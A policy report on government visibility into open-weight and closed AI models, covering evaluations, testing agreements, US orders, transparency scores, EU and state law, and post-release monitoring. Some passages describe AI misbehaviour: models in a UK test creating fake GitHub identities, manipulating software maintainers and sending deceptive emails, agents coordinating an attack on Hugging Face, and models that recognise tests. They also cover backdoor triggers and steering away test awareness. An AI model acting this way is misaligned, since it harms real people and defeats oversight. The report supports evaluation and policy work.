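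A lag in months gives the age of the closed model that an open one has matched. The same lag can mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, because closed models do not improve at a constant rate. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat them. Four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to doing so on ExploitBench. CAISI measured its score at about 61%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, although the number of attempts may have differed. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

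Governments have good reason to run their own tests, because developers choose flattering ones. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its V4 Pro looked as capable as American models only two months older. CAISI included two tests with non-public questions, one of them PortBench, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on their answers. CAISI also chose all its tests before seeing the results.

Outsiders can't check a secret test such as PortBench. If a Chinese model does badly on it, readers of the report can't tell whether the developer trained the model too narrowly for public tests or whether something about PortBench or CAISI's software suits American models better. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, probably because of its prompts, its software and its limits on how much text a model may produce.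 It plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help.

CAISI also answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When it published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, he announced that the report was "clear that American AI dominates". Political oversight does not make the numbers wrong, and Japan's score for GLM-5.2 is good evidence that CAISI's public tests are sound. But the Japanese institute could check only because both the test and the weights were public. Officials who want others to trust the results of their secret tests could let a few outside experts or an allied government run them too.

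### What can evaluators learn from a model's internals?

For most of the results so far, evaluators needed the weights only to run the model and measure its performance. White-box research examines the model's internals. UK AISI notes that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights, and it has already used that access to suppress a large open model's awareness that it was being tested.

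A simple version of the technique uses two sets of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Researchers run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer. They average the activations for each set and subtract the ordinary-use average from the test average, which gives a direction, v. If the activations for a new prompt lie far along v, the model is probably representing that prompt as a test. Researchers can then replace each activation vector h with h − αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength of the change, and check whether the answers differ.

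This would be useful for interpreting CAISI's safeguard results. GLM-5.2 refused requests with an openly malicious purpose but helped with the ExploitBench tasks. It may simply react to malicious wording, or it may have learned that blunt requests for help with a crime usually come from testers. In the second case, its refusal rate would overstate how often it refuses real criminals. An evaluator could search for a direction associated with testing, reduce it, and repeat the 30 requests. If the refusals largely disappeared, officials would have reason to distrust the original result. They would still have to check that the change had not damaged the model's ability to refuse in general, since the direction may represent more than the researchers intended.

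CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompts. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 that someone had retrained to stop refusing, although it had the means to do so. It may have had good reasons to leave such a test out of a public document, or it may have lacked time.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest for evaluators to find. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) warned that these models can behave differently from other models in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Suppose a developer trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contained a particular sequence of five tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 such sequences, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need about 300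 million years to try them all.

Gradients make the search for a backdoor less random, and if the developer has also published an earlier version of the model, the tester can compare the two and concentrate on what changed. But the tester needs some idea of what a suspicious output looks like, and a skilled developer could make the behaviour resemble an ordinary mistake. A search that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. This is also true when a government examines a closed model under a confidential agreement, although the developer could then make the search easier by providing the training data.

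A ban on new open releases would first affect investigations of particular models, such as a search for a backdoor in GLM-5.3's successor. It would slow general research more gradually, as the available models became less like the ones in use.

### What the weights leave out

Even a complete set of tests leaves officials uncertain about how a model produced its answers. ExploitBench uses flaws that people have already found, fixed and written about. The Japanese institute points out that GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, so its score doesn't show whether it remembered an attack or worked one out. Someone with the training data could search it for the flaws. Secret tests such as PortBench avoid part of the problem because a developer is unlikely to have trained on them, but CAISI has to keep writing new ones as old ones leak.

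The weights also don't show what a developer's customers receive. CAISI had to infer from a public listing which version of GLM-5.2 the developer, Z.ai, was running. Z.ai said it would limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users of a "trusted access" programme. An agency can download the public weights and measure what everyone has, but it would need cooperation from Z.ai or a verified user to learn what the company had kept for the programme.

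## What do governments learn about models whose weights stay closed?

If a restriction kept more American models closed, officials could not download them and would depend on what developers agreed to show. Arrangements with developers of closed models already let American and British officials see some models before release and question the people who built them. But these arrangements cover few companies, and a company can decline to take part.

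### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements, promising the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI. In December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess the models' abilities and security, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

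Britain relies on the same kind of cooperation, because UK AISI has no power to demand a model. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding.

A British test from July 2026 shows how much officials can learn about closed models. UK AISI gave hacking tasks to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It connected the models to the internet and turned off key classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. The models were supposed to stay within a test environment, but they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software,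 and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 independent failures.

UK AISI followed this up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Its staff replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognising a test. Evaluators could investigate by reading and altering the models' activations, but Anthropic would have to let them.

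An ordinary customer could not have run the July test, because customers cannot turn the classifiers off. Someone who downloads an open model has no outer safeguards to turn off. But a tester who can examine a closed model with and without its classifiers learns both how dangerous the model is and how well the finished product contains that danger. CAISI could not learn from GLM-5.2's weights how well a finished product contains the model's dangers.

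The July test also shows that an institute can publish unflattering results about companies that cooperate with it. But other researchers have to take more on trust. Japan's institute could repeat CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 without asking anyone, but to repeat UK AISI's test, it would need Anthropic and OpenAI to turn off the same classifiers.

### The order of June 2026

The executive order now in force is weaker than an earlier draft, which would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate advanced models. President Trump cancelled the signing of that draft on 21 May, concerned that it would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* attributes the change largely to objections from AI companies, which argued that compulsory tests would slow them down while Chinese competitors faced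 no such tests.

Trump signed the voluntary version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence.

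Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. Press reports usually describe them as coming before public release, which may be later. Thirty days could be enough for a thorough test, since CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in 22 days. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer may offer less time, a limit that doesn't apply to testing downloaded weights.

The order also doesn't specify whether the access is black-box or white-box. If a restriction replaced published weights with black-box access, officials would see new models earlier but could no longer study their internals.

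The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology might not qualify. The order gives the main role to the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies they consult. CAISI regularly publishes its findings on open models, but the NSA's process is classified. The order does let officials share assessments with developers and researchers.

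### Which models does the August framework cover?

Officials showed the resulting framework to selected companies on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders learned about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Reviewers from several agencies would examine the submitted models, which would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them.

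The effect is that a developer could bring its model within the scope of the review by ceasing to publish weights, while a developer that publishes them stays outside. What officials would gain or lose from a ban on publication therefore depends on how advanced the model is:

| Model | If the developer publishes the weights | If the developer keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Officials can download it on release, but the framework does not cover it | Officials get up to 30 days' access before release, if the developer agrees |
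| Less advanced | Officials can download it on release, but the framework does not cover it | The framework does not cover it, so officials need a separate agreement or must use it as customers |

For a state-of-the-art model, the ban might give officials early but temporary access instead of late but permanent access. For a less advanced model, officials would lose the ability to download the weights and gain nothing under the framework. Most American open models probably belong in the second group, since even GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at its release, was months behind the best closed ones. Axios' sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the most likely to face review.

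The exemption gives an undecided company a small reason to publish its weights, since it would face fewer official checks. But some developers of open models told Nolan they see the exemption as a disadvantage, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. They also did not know whether they could submit their own models voluntarily.

Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might close the gap by extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal. By early December there was no public report that they had done so, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't, because the administration could amend the unpublished framework without announcing it.

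The framework also seems to have moved the review later in a model's development. The order mentions models "under development", but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. A near-final version is better for predicting what the public will get, but officials learn less from it about what a company is doing with its models internally, which can be dangerous well before release.

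OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is an example. OpenAI researchers later traced it to early May, when agents got stuck on security tasks in the evaluation of an unreleased model and began leaving notes for one another in an internal code store. Nolan writes that the notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents exchanged partial attacks and divided up the work. Mitchell reports that the attack on Hugging Face took place between 9 and 13 July and involved 17,600 hacking actions. Officials would have learned little about those notes in May from reviewing a launch-ready model, and even less from published weights, because OpenAI had not released the model.

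### What do the Accord and its audits add?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026, concerns what happens inside companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). (The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX.) The companies promised internal controls on their models' abilities and behaviour, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no way to enforce them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves.

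The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors who examined such controls could therefore look at behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, which a review near release would miss.

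The government may not learn what the auditors find, because none of the published deadlines requires a company to send its auditor's findings to officials or to publish them. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no date by which they must finish. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is less independent than a government tester. For now, officials mainly gain a set of people they could ask for information.

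The Accord does cover two companies that publish open models, Meta and Nvidia, because its commitments apply whether or not a company releases its weights. The Accord could partly make up for the August exemption if the auditors examine open models before release and officials see the results. The companies have not said that either will happen.

| Arrangement | Companies | What officials receive |
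|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | Early versions to test |
| August 2026 framework | Most likely OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Up to 30 days with a near-final closed model |
| September 2026 Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | No test results or model access in the published deadlines |

### How voluntary is the access?

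Companies may have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It had already briefed officials on its plans and the models' abilities, and it told them who the partners were. The general launch followed on 9 July.

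The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing without a law. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, made much the same complaint. The June controls showed that the government can withdraw a model from sale, and any company deciding whether to cooperate will remember that. But the Center for American Progress gives no example of a company that refused a review and suffered for it. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

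This pressure has mixed effects on government visibility. OpenAI's briefing gave officials information about the company's plans and first users that model weights don't contain. The leading companies will probably keep providing such information as long as they fear what the government might do otherwise. But that depends on how one administration uses its powers, and a later one could lose interest or use them differently.

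Voluntary cooperation has nevertheless lasted better than one might expect. The 2024 agreements remained in place after President Biden's order, which contained compulsory testing and reporting rules, was revoked. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* presents the revocation as a turn towards lighter regulation. In July 2026, CAISI published results for Anthropic's models with the outer safeguards off, only weeks after CAISI's parent department had imposed controls on the company.

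### Can voluntary access replace published weights?

The case for replacement is strongest for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop most of them, and all three have agreements with CAISI. Testers with early access to these models can warn the rest of government months before an open model catches up, a warning officials could not get from published weights. That access depends on good relations with a few companies, and goodwill has so far been enough to get officials a great deal of it.

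But officials already have this early access while other companies publish weights, so it does not depend on a restriction. For each model that a restriction kept closed, officials would certainly lose the ability to download the weights, and they would gain early access only if the developer signed an agreement or came within the August framework. The government could also ask developers of open models for access before publication, without restricting anything.

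The objection that voluntary access covers too few firms is therefore largely right about the models a restriction would affect, though it matters less for the handful of companies that already cooperate. A small company that stopped publishing its weights could still approach CAISI, but it would have little to fear if it didn't, and CAISI might prefer to spend its limited staff time on larger developers.

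Secrecy also limits how widely this knowledge is shared within government. The June order makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which is reasonable for trade secrets and details of attacks. But the administration also withheld the rules of the review. Several senators had to write to ask how the framework worked, and Representative Lori Trahan criticised the White House for blocking its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In Mitchell's report, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how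 the programme works.

A congressional committee or state agency that doubted the official findings could commission its own test of an open model. If the model were closed and under confidential review, it would have to persuade the reviewers to share their results or the developer to grant access again. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of advanced models under civilian leadership, where she argues "it can be seen and questioned". A law could also make access compulsory, so that officials would not have to rely on goodwill.

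## Do developers of open models disclose more than developers of closed ones?

Developers of open models disclose more on average than developers of closed ones, but the difference comes from two companies, and neither makes the most capable open models. The evidence therefore gives only weak support to the common assumption that companies which publish weights are also more forthcoming about the rest of their work. CSET wrote before the 2024 NTIA report that many people who build open models are transparent about their work, "often more so than developers of closed models". If so, a restriction could deprive officials of that documentation as well as the weights. Officials can't learn everything a developer knows from published weights or test access alone, including what data it used and what its own staff found in testing.

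### How do open and closed developers score?

The fullest comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of an index published by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and scores 13 companies on 100 questions about the company and its main model. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including tests for risks; and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their totals by almost 10 points on average.

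The average total was 40.69 out of 100, and totals ranged from 14 to 95. In this table, the columns after the total give the percentage of available points that each company earned on a subject:

| Company | Weights | Total | Sources of data | Computing power | Model information | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 92 | 22 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
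| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 17 | 44 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 33 | 22 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 17 | 11 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 58 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 33 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 17 | 11 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
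| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five open developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81, raise the open average. The other three open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, average 30, which is below the closed average. The median is also lower for open developers, at 32 compared with 37 for closed ones.

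The type of customer may explain the high scores better than openness does. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer came second without publishing its weights. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business which builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants more information than an ordinary consumer would. This can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39.

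Developers that publish weights do seem to disclose more about their models' design. All five open developers earned at least 75% of the points for model information, such as size and architecture, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. But these disclosures add little for an official who has the weights, because the downloaded files already show most of the same information. One of the index's 100 points is also for publishing the weights, which gives open developers a slight advantage.

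The difference is less clear on safety. Open developers earned 40% of the points for disclosing risks and closed developers 28%, but without IBM the open figure drops to 25%. On mitigations, the measures a developer trains into a model to reduce risks, closed developers earned 40% and open developers 32%. Only two open developers (IBM and AI21 Labs) and two closed ones (Anthropic and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, which officials would need to know to tell whether the model had solved the test problems or memorized the answers.

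IBM's example may not carry over to more capable models. Its Granite 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and IBM told the researchers that the model cost about $10 million to build. Companies with more expensive models have more to protect. Google said it withholds its computing figures partly because they could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

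### Has the difference changed over time?

Open developers once disclosed more than closed ones, but they had lost that lead by 2025. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), open developers earned 53% of the points for data, computing power and other inputs, while closed developers earned 9%. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the median open developer was 5.5 points ahead overall. By 2025 it was 5 points behind. The average for all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These averages are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition kept only nine questions unchanged, made others stricter, and scored a different group of companies.

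Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024, when the researchers assessed an open model, to 18 in 2025, when they assessed Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. In 2025 it got no points for disclosing data, computing power or other inputs. Closing the model may not be the reason for the drop, since Meta's score also fell, from 60 to 31, while it continued to publish its weights. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, the model the researchers assessed. Mistral had also prepared its own report for the index in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to find its disclosures themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could include information they had not previously published.

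### What can't the index show?

The scorers judged whether a company's answer was specific enough. Wan and colleagues describe no step for checking answers against the company's records or the model, so a high score does not show that the company's statements are true. A company can also earn some points while giving officials very little information. It can earn a point by explaining that it does not have a piece of information and naming the supplier that does, and it can usually earn one by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

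The index also measures only what companies tell the public, so a company with a low score may still be telling a government a good deal. OpenAI's private briefing of officials before it launched GPT-5.6, for example, could not have raised its score. A company can also earn points by publishing long policies on acceptable use and still refuse to answer an official's questions about its training data.

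The choice of companies also matters, because the researchers leave out universities and non-profit groups, some of which publish almost everything. EleutherAI, one of CSET's examples of a transparent open developer, is such a group. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model. So CSET may well be right about open developers in general, but governments are mostly concerned with the strongest models, which large companies make.

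The index also omits some of the companies that matter most in 2026. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu AI, did not respond. Microsoft and Nvidia, which later signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, declined to take part. Moonshot is not among the 13 companies in the index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the project, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The scores cover models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before any of the models CAISI tested in 2026 existed.

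### What do the leading open developers say about safety?

More recent releases resemble those of DeepSeek and Alibaba more than IBM's. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how the company trained the model and how well it performed. According to the European Open Source AI Index, a database of what developers release, Moonshot described its hardware properly but did not release its training code or the weights of the base model, the version before the final stages of training. Moonshot also released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, which left independent researchers to do one.

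Z.ai likewise left hacking and safeguards out of its published results for GLM-5.2. It published hacking scores for GLM-5.3, but a high score also helps sell the model to security companies. Wan and colleagues point out that companies gain sales by publishing test results on their models' abilities, while publishing results on risks may expose them to lawsuits. Both incentives apply whether or not a company publishes its models' weights.

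Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Developers have good reason to keep quiet about their data while authors and publishers are suing AI companies over copyright.

A missing safety report matters less when the weights are published, because outsiders can run the tests themselves, as they did for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. Officials who lost access to the weights would depend more on the developer's own documents, and most leading open developers have so far written poor ones.

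### What does the EU require?

European law requires developers to tell officials more than most of them volunteer. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also give other companies the information they need to build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. The rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025).

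According to AI Tech Connect's *What changes on 2 August 2026*, a developer that releases a model under an open licence is partially exempt and owes only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. A company that publishes its weights but restricts their use may not qualify for this exemption. GLM-5.3, for example, does not use the permissive MIT licence.

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate models as posing it. The developer must then provide all four kinds of documentation. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, however permissive the model's licence is.

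A developer that publishes the weights of an ordinary model has to give officials less documentation than the developer of a closed one. This is reasonable for small developers, but the weights do not replace the missing documentation. Kimi K2.5's developer, for example, published the model's weights but left much else undisclosed.

The Commission can now enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to correct problems. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers address a weakness of the transparency index, because an official with access to a model can check some of what the company wrote about it.

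The AI Office seems likely to use its formal powers sparingly. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* reports that the Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies about compliance, and that it expected these to continue or intensify after August. The law's best-known delay, to the rules for high-risk systems, does not affect the duties in Article 53, which concern AI models themselves rather than particular uses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* says that the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

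Companies can show that they comply with the law by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. When Wan and colleagues wrote, IBM was the only one of the five open developers they studied that had signed. Six of the eight closed developers had signed in full and xAI in part. A company that does not sign still has to obey the law, but the AI Office has to work out how it complies.

### What do American states require?

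In the United States, the main disclosure duties come from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

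The law also applies to developers that publish their models' weights. It defines covered developers by the computing power they used in training. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so the report is due whether a developer offers the model as a download or as a paid service.

New York's RAISE Act now works similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the first version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. The amendments replaced this test with California's two tiers. From 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents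 on how they manage risks, and report safety incidents. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the definition of a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, which again does not refer to weights. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, so the details may still change.

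Most open developers probably fall below the threshold. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations for training, about one 170th of what the state laws require for coverage. Outsiders usually have to estimate the figure, because only IBM and Writer disclosed it for the 2025 index. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations C is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that used 100 billion weights per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. It would exceed the European threshold but not the American one. The formula leaves out some later stages of training, so the true figure could be higher.

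Published weights help with this calculation because they reveal the number of parameters, N. Four of the five open developers in the index also disclosed the size of their training data. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer did. An official can therefore often estimate whether a law covers an open model, but may have to ask the developer of a closed one. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could solve the problem immediately by publishing the computing power behind each model, which they already know.

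### Could federal law override the states?

The state duties may not last. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court or Congress to override one. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, called it unclear whether such challenges would come. By October, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

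Congress could replace the state duties with a federal one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the November elections, Smith expected the mixture of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

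### What would a limit on release do to these duties?

A limit on publishing weights would leave most of these duties unchanged:

| Law | Who owes the duty | Does publishing the weights change it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Yes, an open licence removes two of the four documentation duties |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same companies, usually for models above 10^25 operations | No |
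| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | No |

If Congress barred a large Californian developer from publishing its weights, the company would still have to publish its plan for managing risks and report serious incidents. If it sold access to a new model instead, it would also have to give California a report on that model. It would avoid that report only if it kept the model entirely to itself. The ban would not give California any new right to information.

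Restricting release could increase disclosure in Europe. A developer that had to offer an ordinary model as a closed service would lose the EU AI Act's exemption for open models and have to give the AI Office full technical documentation. European officials would get this documentation but lose access to the weights. American officials would also lose access to the weights, and the Act would give them no right to see the documentation.

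A developer could escape some of these duties by leaving the jurisdiction, but it might have to stop serving customers there as well as move its staff. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it would still formally cover a company that moved abroad but kept serving New Yorkers. The AI Act already covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe.

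The greater loss for officials would be the ability to check what developers tell them, as CAISI did with Z.ai's published scores. If a developer kept its weights private, an American state would have little to compare the developer's safety report with. California and New York do not require an independent audit, but Illinois does under a law passed in mid-2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor with access to the company's models and records could check claims about training data that nobody can check from the weights.

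## Can anyone monitor how an open-weight model is used after release?

Nobody can monitor all the use of an open-weight model, because a copy on a private machine sends nothing back to its developer. When a model's weights are open, governments therefore lose more information about its use than about anything else. But officials also get only limited information about how closed services are used, because each company sees only its own customers and mostly decides for itself what to disclose.

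### One user, two paths

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status report included a hashtag the operators had launched, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot next to memes attacking Takaichi.

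The user also pasted in reports that described the wider operation, including 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics for harassing critics of the Chinese government. According to the reports, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this and knew about the claim only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the text.

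The table compares what happens when such a user works with ChatGPT and with a private copy of an open model.

| Step | ChatGPT | Private copy of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The user opens an account with OpenAI | The user downloads the weights, and the website may record the download |
| Asking for help | The request and the answer pass through OpenAI's servers | The request and the answer stay on the user's machines |
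| Meeting a refusal | OpenAI can see the attempt | The user can reword the request or retrain the model, and nobody else knows |
| Investigation | OpenAI reads the conversations and searches the internet for matching activity | Investigators start from the published posts |
| Response | OpenAI bans the account and can alert the authorities | Social media companies can delete posts, but nobody can withdraw the model |

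Investigators can still learn something about the second path from its results. By the user's count, social media companies took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. But someone who saw only the memes would not have known about the plan, the staff or the other targets. OpenAI knew about all three, but its model's refusal did not stop the campaign.

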